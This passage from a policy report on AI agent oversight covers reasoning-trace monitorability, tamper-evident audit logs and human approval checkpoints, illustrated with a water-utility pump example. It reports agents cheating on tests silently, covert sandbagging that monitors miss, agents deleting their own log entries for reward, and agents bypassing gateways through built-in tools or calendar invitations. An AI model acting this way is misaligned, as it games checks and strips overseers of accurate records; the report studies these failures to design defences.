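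Critics doubt that this will last. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a commentary on the system card, predicts that within a year reasoning monitors will very probably be unable to do the job OpenAI now gives them, and sees no promising backup. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* notes that the company had promised extra reasoning monitoring for the same model whose reasoning had become harder to monitor. O'Keefe and Winter argue that developers must not give up the ability to scrutinise their models in exchange for capability.

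Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepts much of the diagnosis. He writes that OpenAI's ability to rely on reasoning monitors is "progressively diminishing", and that no developer has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hopes that new methods, such as monitors that read a network's internal activity, can make up for the loss. He also wants governments to turn companies' voluntary safety commitments into mandatory standards for continued development, enforced by outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies. That would be a stricter legal regime than the one under which OpenAI released Astra.

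### Why punishing bad thoughts can backfire

The main argument against a simpler rule, penalising developers whose models write down plans to cheat, deceive or exceed their authority, comes from experiments that Baker and colleagues published in 2025. As Davies and Bearman describe the result, penalising particular content in a trace during training pressures the model to hide its bad intentions instead of changing what it does.

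Suppose a coding agent in training earns 10 points whenever its program passes a set of tests. Some tasks are too hard for it, but it can fake a pass. The developer reads its reasoning traces and deducts 5 points whenever one mentions cheating.

| What the agent does on a hard task | Points for passing | Penalty for the trace | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries honestly and fails | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cheats and writes that it is cheating | 10 | −5 | 5 |
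| Cheats and writes nothing about it | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Training strengthens whatever scores highest, which here is silent cheating. Raising the penalty to 20 points doesn't help, because open cheating then scores −10 while silent cheating still scores 10. The developer could fix this only by detecting the faked pass itself and withholding the points, but a developer who could do that reliably wouldn't have needed to penalize the reasoning trace.

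A law can create the same incentive indirectly. If a regulator fined a utility every time an agent's trace contained the words "the user did not authorise this", the utility would look for a model that never wrote them, and developers would supply one. The fines would fall while the unauthorised actions continued. Penalties should therefore be based on what the agent did, and on missing or altered records. Investigators should be free to use a trace as a lead, and monitors to block an action based on its trace. But if a developer then uses the blocked runs to train the next model, the pressure to keep such words out of traces returns.

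### Could the law forbid training on traces?

A law could turn the advice into a ban on developers rewarding or punishing a model for the content of its reasoning. Pachocki describes a very similar rule as OpenAI's own practice. Such a law would face four difficulties.

The boundary between an agent's reasoning and its other output is blurring, because its reasoning is now mixed with messages to people, messages to other agents and instructions to tools. Developers have to supervise many of these messages and instructions, for example to prevent abusive emails, and the habits a model learns in its messages may spread to its private reasoning.

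Developers can also break the rule by accident. OpenAI has disclosed that it unintentionally graded the reasoning of several models during training, including GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Outsiders would struggle to detect even a deliberate breach, because the evidence is in the training setup, which developers guard closely.

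The prohibition might also forbid something useful. In process supervision, a developer rewards each good step of reasoning as well as the final result. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says future research may show that this is the right approach even if it makes traces harder to monitor.

The most serious problem with the prohibition is that it probably would not have prevented Astra's decline. OpenAI says it is fairly confident that the model's greater control over its traces was not caused by significant direct pressure on the reasoning. If so, a company can obey the rule and still lose the property the rule was meant to protect. The prohibition may still be worth having, since Baker's result gives good reason to expect things to be worse without it, but lawmakers should not expect it to be enough.

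### Requiring developers to report the decline

The mildest option is disclosure. Davies and Bearman compiled 21 measurements that a developer could publish about a model's reasoning, scored them for usefulness and practicality, and chose five. The five track a chain of conditions: a trace has to exist, be readable, reflect the model's real reasoning, let a monitor catch harm, and add something to what the actions already show. If several measurements worsen together, the earliest failed condition shows where monitoring began to fail. Much of the evidence already exists for Astra.

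| Indicator | What the developer would disclose | Evidence on GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Access and architecture | Raw traces and relevant design details, to qualified outsiders | Apollo Research had two days with visible reasoning. OpenAI has not confirmed the reports of a looped design. |
| Naturalness | An average readability score from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow) | AISI could generally follow the reasoning but found more unclear phrases. |
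| Faithfulness | Results from several tests, covering each way a trace can mislead | In two sets of tests, traces left out something that had changed the answer. |
| Detection | The share of harmful behaviour that the monitoring system misses | Almost none for sabotage, with a specialised monitor that saw everything. Most of it for covert sandbagging. |
| Uplift | How much better monitors do with the trace than without it | Traces still help, but less than they did with GPT-5.6 Sol. |

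Davies and Bearman audited OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and found that all three fully disclosed only the last indicator, uplift, and partly disclosed the other four. For each indicator, at least one company had reported something, so reporting all five seems feasible. It would take little extra work, because these companies already publish long safety reports with each model.

Davies and Bearman let each developer choose its own tests, partly so that nobody can train a model to pass one particular test, but the results remain hard to compare. It might be better to require one common test, which the regulator changes regularly, alongside whatever tests the developer prefers. Even then, the results could mislead. When OpenAI asked Astra to become less monitorable, its reasoning became harder to monitor, but asking it to become more monitorable did not make its reasoning any easier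 to monitor. This is mildly reassuring, because a regulator has more to fear from a model that can look more monitorable than it is.

Reporting reveals a decline in readability but does not stop it. OpenAI published its results on Astra, drew a good deal of criticism, and released the model on the same day. Disclosure works mainly by giving other people information they can act on. Most of the leading developers say they value readable reasoning, and in 2025 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta joined Korbak and colleagues in calling it a "fragile" opportunity. But each company may hesitate to make sacrifices for it while its rivals do not, and disclosure could also reassure them that others are doing the same.

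In *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Delaney, Guest and Araujo of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy call that burden the monitorability tax. Their recommendations are meant to be worthwhile whether the tax is large or small. They recommend that developers publish monitorability results, that governments build the means to verify compliance with rules they might later adopt, and that outside researchers look for ways to monitor new architectures in case efforts to preserve existing ones fail. The research on new architectures now looks more urgent than it did in 2025.

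### Restricting how developers build models

A stronger rule would restrict the architecture. The simplest version would ban leading models from reasoning in loops or internal states beyond some limit. Lawmakers could define that limit in terms of opaque serial depth. In the earlier example, a ceiling of 200 steps would allow the ordinary 100-layer network and forbid the one that loops eight times.

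Such a rule would act before a model exists, when changing course is easiest, and would treat competitors alike, at least within one country. But it would give up whatever speed and ability the forbidden designs offer, and nobody outside the companies can say how much that is. It would also miss a good part of the problem, because OpenAI found that better text prediction improves unwritten reasoning too. A model could stay under the 200-step ceiling and still do more within those steps each year. OpenAI also says it is quite confident that architecture does not account for Astra's increased control over its traces.

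Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, who both worked on the Korbak paper, have proposed a more flexible approach. As Davies and Bearman summarise it, they want developers to keep transparent architectures, through commitments or possibly regulation, and to accept closer scrutiny of training practices that might make reasoning opaque. A developer that moved away from written reasoning would have to show that its model had not become harder to monitor. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, which has the information, and would permit a looped model if someone had learned to read its internal reasoning.

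Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research ask for less. They want developers to report their models' opaque serial depth, with outside verification, and to publish a policy on which architectures might reduce monitorability and how they would weigh that loss against better performance. Verification would be delicate under either proposal. Anthropic says it would generally try to share architectural details with outside evaluators when they are highly relevant to a risk assessment, but warns that there is a high risk of such details leaking.

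A demonstration also needs a pass mark. OpenAI says it will not accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations, but it did not quantify that limit when it released Astra. A regulator could require companies to set a number before training begins, when they have no finished product to defend.

### Restricting where hard-to-read models may work

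The remaining option is to let developers build what they like but limit what opaque models may control. This would extend the graded duty, under which an agent's obligations increase with its power. Agents would qualify for more dangerous work if a monitor could judge them well.

The grading would need to depend on the kind of task as well as the size of the possible harm. OpenAI's tests suggest that many highly destructive acts are obvious without a reasoning trace. A reviewer can tell from the actions alone that an agent has disabled a monitoring system or deleted a database, and a checkpoint can block such an action before it happens. Traces matter most where misconduct looks like an honest mistake. If an agent reviewing safety tests fails to report a fault, the log will look the same whether the agent overlooked the fault or ignored it on purpose.

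At the water utility, an opaque model could reasonably schedule the pumps if a supervisor had to approve every shutdown and fixed rules protected the standby pump. The utility should be more reluctant to let the same model inspect the pumps' vibration data and decide which bearings are safe for another year. No step in that job looks dangerous at the time, so a bad judgment might go unnoticed until a pump failed. A more readable model would suit the job better, even at a higher price, or an engineer could recheck a sample of the decisions.

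This approach sacrifices less capability than an architecture ban, because an opaque model could still do research, write software for review and handle work that is easy to reverse. It would also keep some value if traces became less readable in every model, since an operator that could not find a readable one would have to rely on narrower permissions, checkpoints and human rechecking. Work would then be slower and take more staff time. The main weakness of this approach is that it depends on honest, current measurements of each model, which most operators cannot make themselves. A utility can test whether its log records a pump command, but unless someone independent of the developer has checked, it has to take the developer's word for what a monitor can see in the model's reasoning.

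## How can an audit trail be made complete and hard to alter?

The water utility may never see its model's raw reasoning, but it owns the software that sends commands to the pumps, so it can decide what that software records. Engineers can detect later changes to a record reliably and at low cost. Detecting an action that nobody recorded is much harder, and the best-known techniques barely help.

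### From request to stored record

When the agent switches off Pump 3, a well-designed system would go through these steps:

1. The operations manager asks for a lower electricity bill. The software gives the task a number and notes who asked.
2. The model requests a tool call, "Pump 3 off". The request goes to a gateway, a separate program that every command to the pumps has to pass through.
3. The gateway identifies the agent, checks that its permissions cover the command, and finds the rule that requires approval.
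4. The gateway holds the command and sends the approval request to the shift supervisor. It keeps the exact text of the request with the answer.
5. After the supervisor approves, the gateway records that it is about to send the command, sends it, and adds the pump controller's reply.

The stored record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who asked | Operations manager, task 87 |
| Agent | Pump scheduler, with the versions of its model and software |
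| Permission | Pump control, from operations manager |
| Inputs | References to the saved prompt, electricity prices and maintenance schedule |
| Approval | No. 212, shift supervisor, 14:05:10, with the text of the request |
| Tool call | Pump 3 off, 14:05:12 |
| Result | Controller reports Pump 3 stopped, 14:05:40 |
| Reasoning | Reference to the trace of 14:04:31 |

*Agent Flight Recorder* uses a similar set of eight fields but leaves out the reasoning trace. Its designers argue that traces differ between providers and may contain private or proprietary material, and that a provider's contract may forbid customers to log them. These are fair reasons to keep the text of a trace out of the main log, but not to leave out a reference to it. The utility can store whatever version of the trace it receives separately, under stricter access. It has to record the reference when the agent acts, because,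 as *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues, an agent's reasoning generally can't be reconstructed later from a saved copy of its state.

A log can contain every action and still be useless if its entries lack detail. *Auditable Agents* (2026) distinguishes between the share of relevant actions that appear in a log and whether each entry has enough detail to reconstruct what happened. An entry that reads "pump command sent" without identifying the pump or the command would count towards the first measure but fail the second.

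*Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (Solozobov, 2026) examined sample traces in six vendors' formats and found that an investigator could recover between 42.9% and 85.7% of the information needed for governance, depending on the format. The only gap common to all six was the reasoning trace. This is weak evidence about real deployments, because the study used one demonstration example per format and a single person did the classifying.

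Labelled fields also make a log much easier to search. *Agent Flight Recorder* describes a search, in a simulated incident, for the moment when a safety rule evaluated a destructive command. A text search of an ordinary log returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a search of the labelled fields returned just the correct one.

Investigators need some evidence about the system around the agent. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a bank whose assistant recommends a mortgage that turns out to be unsuitable. To investigate, the bank must know which model version and standing instructions were in use that day, and who approved them. In many organisations, those facts are scattered across configuration files, software tools and emails. The paper proposes recording every configuration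 change, approval and waiver of a normal control in the same trail, with the name of the person who decided and the reason.

### Recording at the gateway

Recording actions inside the agent's own code is easiest, but such records tend to be incomplete. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) examined ZeroClaw, an open-source agent framework of about 200 files. ZeroClaw has a component for reporting events in a standard form but doesn't enforce its use, and 68 files bypass it and write their own messages. The framework also has no structured audit trail of the agent's actions.

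An agent with access to its log may also be able to change it. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) cites cases in which agents deleted entries about themselves, sometimes on request and sometimes unprompted, when doing so raised their reward. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers put 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's surrounding software kept about itself. A tamper-evident version of that log revealed none of them, while a log kept outside the software revealed all 28.

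The gateway is a better place because, as *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out, the agent's identity, its permission and the evidence for its action must all be brought together when it calls a tool. Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, describes a gateway that runs, with its rules and log, on a separate machine for which the agent has no password.

A gateway records only what passes through it, however. Kodathala tested two agent products without switching off their built-in tools for running commands, editing files and using the web. The model performed the sensitive action with those tools and never consulted the gateway. Kodathala proposes three remedies, from weakest to strongest:

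- a program that checks the agent's settings and raises an error if it finds overlapping tools
- a network on which the gateway is the agent's only way out
- passwords that exist only on the gateway, which uses them on the agent's behalf after it has authorised a command

If only the gateway holds the pump controller's password, an agent that reaches the controller by another route still cannot operate the pumps. The exception is an agent that steals a password elsewhere, as agents did at Hugging Face.

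The operator also has to decide what happens when logging fails. Many designers let the agent continue, so that a fault in the log never stops the work. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) gives two examples of how this can lose records. Open Policy Agent, a program that checks requests against rules, holds its records in memory and drops the oldest if space runs out. The builders of a gateway for language models reported that their first audit queue silently lost data in live use. A stricter draft internet standard, Agent Audit Trail, requires a record before any high-risk action.

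For the pump scheduler, the sensible response to a log outage depends on the command. The gateway should refuse to switch off a standby pump, because leaving it running costs only $1.50 an hour in electricity. It should still allow an emergency start, and store the record in the gateway until the log recovers.

### Hash chains

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code of fixed length. SHA-256, the most common one in these systems, produces a 32-byte code. The same text always gives the same code, changing one character gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code.

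In a hash chain, the hash of each record also depends on the hash before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1) || r(i))

Here r(i) is record number i, h(i) is its hash, H is the hash function, and || means joining two pieces of text end to end. The first record uses an agreed starting value.

A toy version makes the effect easy to check by hand. Each record is a time written as a number, so 14:04:58 becomes 140458. Each new hash is the last three digits of (3 × previous hash + record), and the starting hash is 0.

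| Record | Time | Original hash | Hash after an edit to record 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Approval request sent | 14:04:58, edited to 14:03:58 | 458 | 358 |
| 2. Supervisor approves | 14:05:10 | 884 | 584 |
| 3. Command sent | 14:05:12 | 164 | 264 |

The edit makes it look as though the supervisor thought for 72 seconds instead of 12. If the forger changes only the time, an auditor who recalculates the first hash gets 358, but the log contains 458. If the forger corrects that hash too, the second one no longer matches. The forger has to recalculate every hash to the end of the log, which changes the last one from 164 to 264. Anyone who noted down 164 on Tuesday can tell that someone has rewritten the log. Finding a different edit that also ends in 164 is easy with this toy function, but not with SHA-256.

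The newest record is the weakest point because no later record depends on it. *Agent Flight Recorder* tested tampering at ten positions in a log of 10,000 records. The chain alone exposed edits and deletions at nine positions but missed them at the last record.

### Proving one record among a million

To check an old record against the latest hash in a chain, an auditor must recalculate every hash that follows it. A Merkle tree makes this much quicker. The software hashes every record, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating the pairing until a single hash, called the root, is left. Each round halves the number of hashes, so eight records take three rounds and a million take 20.

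To prove that the Pump 3 record is among the million, the utility gives the auditor the record and the neighbouring hash from each of the 20 rounds, which comes to 640 bytes of hashes. The auditor combines them in order and should get the root. If anyone has changed the record, the result will be different. The auditor never sees the other 999,999 records, which matters when they concern other people.

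Merkle trees have long been used outside AI. *Right to History* (2026) notes that Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify secure websites, has used them on a very large scale. *Agent Flight Recorder* chains the records to preserve their order, builds a Merkle tree over each batch of 100, and chains the roots of the trees so that a missing batch can also be detected. In the tampering test, adding the trees also exposed the changes to the last record.

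### Signatures and outside copies

A hash can reveal that a record has changed, but not who wrote it. To show who wrote it, the writer adds a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a private key can produce and that anyone can check with the matching public key. *Agent Flight Recorder* recommends a signature that ties the approver to the specific action. Without one, any program with access to the log could have added the line "approval no. 212". Some systems, including Kodathala's gateway for users' messages, use one shared secret key instead. This is weaker in a dispute between companies, since anyone who can check such a code could also have forged it.

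An operator could still rewrite the whole log, recalculate every hash and sign everything again with its own keys. To guard against this, the operator can regularly send the latest hash to an outside party. If the utility sends it to a timestamping service every hour, the investigator can recalculate the hash for Tuesday at 15:00 on Friday and compare it with the service's copy. If they match, nobody has altered the records from before 15:00 since the service received the hash. The service receives only a 32-byte code, which reveals nothing about the pumps.

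Someone who controls the machine can rewrite any records added since the operator last deposited a hash elsewhere, so the interval between deposits matters. If the log gains one record a second and the operator deposits a hash every 100 records, that person can rewrite up to 100 seconds of records.

Outside copies also expose a subtler fraud, in which an operator keeps two versions of the log and shows them to different people. Each version is internally consistent, so checking one alone cannot reveal the fraud. *Agent Flight Recorder* detected it in all ten trials, but only with outside copies.

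That system stores its hashes on a public blockchain. Its designers project a cost of $2.30 per 100,000 records on a low-cost network, compared with $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. They acknowledge that a neutral timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler for companies that can agree on one, and that the blockchain is mainly useful when they haven't. A law could name the recipient of the hashes in advance, which would remove most of the reason for using a blockchain.

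A tamper-evident log may satisfy a rule but achieve little without an independent check. FINOS, an open-source foundation for the finance industry, warns in its guidance *Agent Decision Audit and Explainability* that logs which only the operator can produce or vouch for formally meet a record-keeping duty but weaken its purpose.

### False entries and missing ones

All of these methods protect what the recorder wrote, whether or not it was true. If the controller wrongly reports that Pump 3 has stopped, the utility will preserve the false report. The best safeguard is an independent measurement, such as the station's electricity meter, which should show a drop of 10 kilowatts at about 14:05:40 if the pump did stop. If an attacker takes over the recording machine, the older records remain protected, but nobody can trust anything the machine writes afterwards.

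An omission is harder to find. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* gives a short proof that, if the operator chooses which records to submit, signatures, hash chains and outside copies cannot show that an agent never broke a rule. Suppose the agent switched off a second pump without permission and the operator left that out of the records. The remaining records and their hashes would be the same as if the agent had never switched it off.

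Sequence numbers help auditors detect some missing records. If the gateway numbers each command before sending it, and the log goes from 4,411 to 4,413, an auditor can tell that record 4,412 is missing. But a command that bypassed the gateway never had a number, and an operator who suppresses a record before numbering it leaves no gap.

A stronger check compares the trail with the target system's own log. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) states that every change in the target must match a record of an approved and completed action, and every such record must match a change. If the pump controller's log has 31 shutdowns for October and the audit trail has 30, the utility has to find out why. The agent may have gone around the gateway, the gateway may have lost a record, or an engineer may have pressed a button at the station. A record without a shutdown would suggest a false entry,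 and the rule also catches a command that reached the wrong pump. The comparison helps less with actions that don't change the target, such as reading a confidential file, unless the target logs those too.

An auditor can also use the overlap between incomplete logs to estimate how many actions are missing from all of them. Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. Suppose the gateway's log has 90 actions, a network log has 80, and 72 appear in both. The network log recorded 72 of the gateway's 90 actions, or 80%. If it also recorded 80% of all actions, there were 100 in total. The two logs contain 98 different actions between them, so about two are in neither.

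The calculation assumes that the logs fail independently, so the estimate will be too low if one crash stops both. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* found that two such logs were not enough by themselves, since the estimated range contained the true number in only 10 of 277 runs. A record of the state in which the agent left the system made it possible to count the missing actions. Even a good estimate gives only the number of missing actions, and the investigator still has to find them.

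The latest revision of the Agent Audit Trail draft also includes signed statements that a log is complete. These don't prove completeness either, but they make a named person or company answerable for a false statement, which may be more useful in court than another hash.

### When agents delegate to other agents

Records become harder to connect when one agent gives work to another. Suppose the pump scheduler asks a second agent for electricity prices and a third for the maintenance calendar, and each writes its own log. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a working five-agent system with this problem. To follow one request, an engineer has to join the logs of every agent it reached.

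The usual solution is for the software to give every step in a task the same trace number, which is unrelated to a reasoning trace. Each timed step, called a span, also records its own number and the number of the step that led to it. An investigator can then follow "read the maintenance calendar" back to the scheduler's request and from there to the manager.

OpenTelemetry, an open standard for data of this kind, has conventions for naming these steps. According to *The Two-Ledger Model* (2026), the conventions now cover agents, workflows and the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tools, but their status is still "Development". A separate web standard, W3C Trace Context, defines how services pass the identifiers to one another. A law could reasonably require shared identifiers now, but writing the OpenTelemetry conventions into it would be premature.

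A shared trace number still does not establish whose authority an agent was using. Suppose that on Tuesday the scheduler is working on both the manager's savings target and an engineer's request to prepare for the bearing replacement. Both tasks involve reading the calendar and sending pump commands. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) proves that ordinary logs can be identical whichever request an action belonged to, in which case no later analysis of them can determine which request it was. Retries and helper agents also start new traces, which breaks up the record further. In two of the paper's three simulated workflows, the actions under a typical request were split into 35 and 55 unconnected pieces.

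They propose that the gateway issue a separate identifier for each grant of authority and tie it to a person whose identity the gateway has checked. When an agent passes work on, the new grant points back to the old one. The agent must not choose the identifier, because it could then attribute its actions to someone else. If an action arrives without an identifier, the gateway marks the authority as unknown rather than leaving the field blank, because an investigator couldn't tell whether a blank meant that nobody authorised the action or that the log was faulty.

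Whoever runs the orchestration layer, the software that divides the work among the agents, should keep the identifiers consistent, because the individual agents' operators may see only their own part. When agents belong to different companies, neither company may want to show the other its log. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that each company publish a signed pointer to the relevant entry, with a few harmless details such as the model version. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, the company that carries out a delegated action also stores the hash of the entry in which the other company asked for it. Such records would not have helped in the Hugging Face case, because the agents there were intruders and nobody had delegated anything to them across company boundaries.

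### Speed and storage

Tamper-evident logging is fast enough for almost any agent. *Agent Flight Recorder* took about 48 microseconds to record a typical event, compared with 20 for a plain log. About one event in a hundred took up to 30 milliseconds, because the system was closing a batch and signing its root. *AuditWeave* (2026), a similar system, was 93 times slower than adding items to a simple list in memory, but still recorded about 44,600 events a second on one processor core.

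For comparison, each model call in Kodathala's tests took between 1.1 and 12.5 seconds. Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source library and describe its overhead as modest, but give no measurements. The systems' designers reported all these figures themselves, but the margin is so wide that even a large error would hardly matter.

The storage needed depends mainly on how much text the operator keeps. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) reports that a typical agent run has between tens and a few hundred steps, and gives 64 as an example. Suppose each of those 64 steps produces one 512-byte record, the size in *Agent Flight Recorder*. Suppose also that 30 of the steps are model calls, and that the prompt grows steadily to 100,000 tokens of four bytes each. The table compares a utility that runs 1,000 tasks a month with a company that runs 100 million.

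| What the operator keeps for a year | Utility | Large company |
|---|---|---|
| Action records only | 0.4 gigabytes | 39 terabytes |
| Prompt text, with each piece stored once | 4.8 gigabytes | 480 terabytes |
| The full prompt at every model call | 72 gigabytes | 7,200 terabytes |

At an assumed price of 2 cents per gigabyte a month, the utility could keep every prompt in full for less than $2 a month. By the end of the year, the large company would pay about $144,000 a month to do the same, or about $9,600 if it stored only what each prompt added to the one before, which would lose no information. Storage cost is therefore a poor argument against a duty to keep logs. FINOS points out that an agent told to write out its reasons before each tool call also generates more text, which the operator pays for whether or not anyone stores it.

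### Logs as a target for thieves

A complete log is valuable to a criminal. Anyone who read the utility's log could learn which pumps are out of service and when, who can approve commands, and possibly passwords that the agent included in its tool calls. The entry about Pump 1 that helped the investigator would also help someone planning to cut off the town's water.

FINOS accepts that the risk of a leak can outweigh the benefit of a log. The lowest of its four record-keeping tiers logs only basic security events, such as failed logins. It is meant for low-stakes work that people check anyway, such as writing software that a colleague reviews, and the organisation has to write down why the tier is appropriate. The highest tier, for dangerous or fully autonomous work, requires a full audit trail with tamper-evident protection.

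Between these extremes, an operator can keep less of the sensitive text. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) recommends removing sensitive details, limiting how long records are kept, or keeping summaries. The library by Ojewale and colleagues can store hashes of requests and answers instead of the full text, with an optional short preview. But a hash can only confirm a text that somebody still has. If the utility kept only the hash of the pump scheduler's prompt, the investigator could not find out whether the prompt had included the maintenance schedule.

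*Agent Flight Recorder* has a better compromise. The main log contains hashes and basic facts such as the time and the tool, while the full content sits in a separate encrypted store with a different key for each event. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand gets three keys and cannot read the full content of the others. However, the software derives all the keys in a batch from a single batch key, so if a court orders the operator to hand over that key, the whole batch becomes readable.

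The gateway becomes a more attractive target when it holds the rules, the log and everyone's passwords. Kodathala accepts that an attacker who fully controls the gateway defeats the design. It would be safer to send the records straight to another machine, where the gateway can add entries but cannot change or delete them. Ojewale and colleagues would also log every inspection of the log, so that an operator can see who has read it.

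### Erasing personal data

Data-protection laws, such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), give people the right to have their personal data erased in some circumstances. An audit trail contains such data, including the supervisor's name and the twelve seconds they spent on the request. An agent that issues refunds would also record customers' names and addresses. But if an operator deletes a record from a hash chain, the chain no longer verifies, so a lawful erasure looks the same as tampering.

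The common solution is to encrypt the personal content and later destroy the key. In Kodathala's system, the chain covers a hash of the content, not the encrypted content. To erase something, the operator clears the encrypted content, keeps the rest of the record, and adds a record of the erasure. The chain still verifies, and anyone can tell that an action took place, but nobody can read the details.

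Several things can go wrong with this:

- **Recoverable keys:** In *Agent Flight Recorder*, destroying the key for one event is not enough, because anyone with the batch key can calculate it again. The operator has to destroy the batch key and first re-encrypt everything in the batch that it needs to keep.
- **Backups:** A copy of the key or of the unencrypted text may survive in a backup that the operator has forgotten.
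- **Guessable content:** A computer can hash all ten million possible seven-digit phone numbers in a few seconds and see which one matches the hash left in the log. The software can prevent this by mixing a random value into the text before hashing it, and deleting that value along with the key.
- **Revealing details:** An entry that reads "shift supervisor, Tuesday, 14:05" identifies one person to anybody with the staff rota, even without a name.

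Partly for these reasons, *Agent Flight Recorder* says that whether destroying a key satisfies the GDPR depends on the jurisdiction, how easily someone could link the remaining details to a person, and the operator's retention policy.

Erasure can also be used to destroy evidence. If the utility destroyed the key to the approval request the morning after the accident, the chain would still verify, but the investigator could not learn that the request had not mentioned Pump 1. An operator should therefore not be able to destroy such a key on its own before the legal retention period ends. For the most dangerous actions, an outside party could keep a second copy of the key until then.

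## When should an agent have to stop, and do the stops work?

A hash chain would protect approval no. 212 from tampering for as long as the utility kept its log, but it would not improve the decision. A checkpoint prevents harm only if software holds the right commands for review and the reviewer notices what is wrong with them. Software can hold commands fairly reliably, but the published evidence about reviewers is much less encouraging, which affects where a law should require stops.

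### What happens at a checkpoint

1. The agent requests a command. The gateway compares it with rules that people wrote in advance.
2. If a rule requires approval, the gateway holds the command. The agent can wait or do other work, but it has no way to send the command itself.
3. The gateway shows a reviewer the exact command, what it will change and how hard the change would be to undo.
4. The reviewer approves, edits or refuses the command. The gateway records the decision along with what the reviewer saw.
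5. The gateway runs the command the reviewer approved and no other. If the agent changes a detail or the approval expires, it has to ask again.

Existing products offer the choices in step 4. Bengio and colleagues note that LangChain's software lets a person approve, edit or reject each tool call, and that Amazon's Bedrock Agents can hand an action over to a person, who can change its details or add missing context. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) suggests fitting the form of approval to the action. A yes or no is enough for opening a database, while a complicated plan may need editing, and a reviewer might have to justify a high-risk decision in writing.

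The water utility went wrong at step 3, where the agent wrote the request itself and left out the work on Pump 1. A better gateway would add facts from the utility's own systems: "Switch off standby Pump 3? Takes 40 minutes to restart. Pump 1 is out on Thursday, so Pump 2 would have no backup. Saves $1,080 a month." This is about as short as the original, and a supervisor could hardly miss the problem. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, explains complex commands in plain language, including any side effects. This helps people who can't read the command, but an explanation written by the agent may repeat the agent's mistake.

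The rule in step 1 belongs in the software around the agent. IMDA prefers this to instructions in the agent's prompt, especially for riskier actions, partly because different users write different prompts. A fixed rule can still miss an unusual route to the same result. In a submission to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Anthropic (2026) describes an agent without email access that discovers it can pass on a message by editing a calendar invitation. A rule about the "send email" command would miss this. Extending the rule to any text that reaches another person would catch it, but would also cause many more stops.

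### Letting the agent run, or letting a program ask it

Most of the agents described so far run until something stops them. The model chooses each step, and the designers try to anticipate every kind of step that should make the agent stop.

In the alternative design, ordinary software controls the order of the work and consults the model only at set decision points. A program for paying invoices might read each invoice, use the model to check whether it matches the order, ask a person about any amount over $1,000, and then pay. The model never chooses the next step, so it cannot skip the human check. The log also shows exactly which question the model answered.

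A pump program built this way might ask the model only how much pumping to move to nighttime. The model could not choose to switch off Pump 3 unless a programmer had included that option, and the programmer would have had good reason to find out first how long the pump takes to restart.

However, a fixed program cannot handle unforeseen problems, which are often the reason a company wanted an agent. It will also act on a wrong answer from the model, so if the model classifies a forged invoice as matching the order, the program pays it. According to IMDA, most business deployments already combine fixed rules with some autonomy. The utility could sensibly let the model plan freely but put every pump shutdown through a fixed sequence that includes a person.

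### Singapore's four triggers

IMDA names four kinds of action that might need human approval:

| Trigger | IMDA's examples | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| High stakes | Editing sensitive data, final decisions in medicine or law, actions that may create liability | Actions that look minor, such as submitting a web form |
| Irreversibility | Permanently deleting data, sending messages, making payments | Actions that are slow to reverse, such as stopping Pump 3 |
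| Unusual behaviour | Opening a database outside the agent's work, choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median | Harmful actions that the agent takes every day |
| Limits set by the user | Purchases above an amount the user chooses | Many small purchases below that amount |

Only the trigger for unusual behaviour can catch an action that nobody thought to list, which was the difficulty in the Hugging Face break-in. This trigger needs a record of normal behaviour and a well-chosen threshold for stopping. If an agent stops whenever a delivery route is at least twice the median length, and 2% of ordinary routes are that long, an agent that plans 500 routes a day will stop ten times a day for no good reason.

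Applied literally, the triggers would stop agents far too often. IMDA counts sending a message as irreversible, so a customer-service agent would have to stop before every email, even though nearly all of its replies would be harmless. An operator needs a way to choose among the possible stops.

### A simple stopping rule

A stop is worth having when

p × L × d > c

where p is the chance that the action causes harm, L is the loss if it does, d is the chance that review catches the problem, and c is the cost of the review, including any delay. The left-hand side is the loss that the stop can be expected to prevent.

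Suppose p is 0.1%, d is 60% and c is $15, the cost of 15 minutes of a supervisor's time at $60 an hour. For an action that could lose $500,000, the stop prevents an expected loss of 0.001 × $500,000 × 0.6, or $300. That is 20 times the cost of review, so the agent should stop. For an action that could lose $2,000, the stop prevents an expected loss of only $1.20, so the operator should just log the action. At these values, a stop is worth its cost when the possible loss is more than $25,000.

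Nobody knows p precisely for a new agent, but in clear cases even a large error in p doesn't change the rule's answer. A stop before the $500,000 action would still be worth $30 if p were ten times smaller, and a stop before the $2,000 action would be worth only $12 if p were ten times larger. A precise estimate of p matters mainly for actions whose stakes fall between these two.

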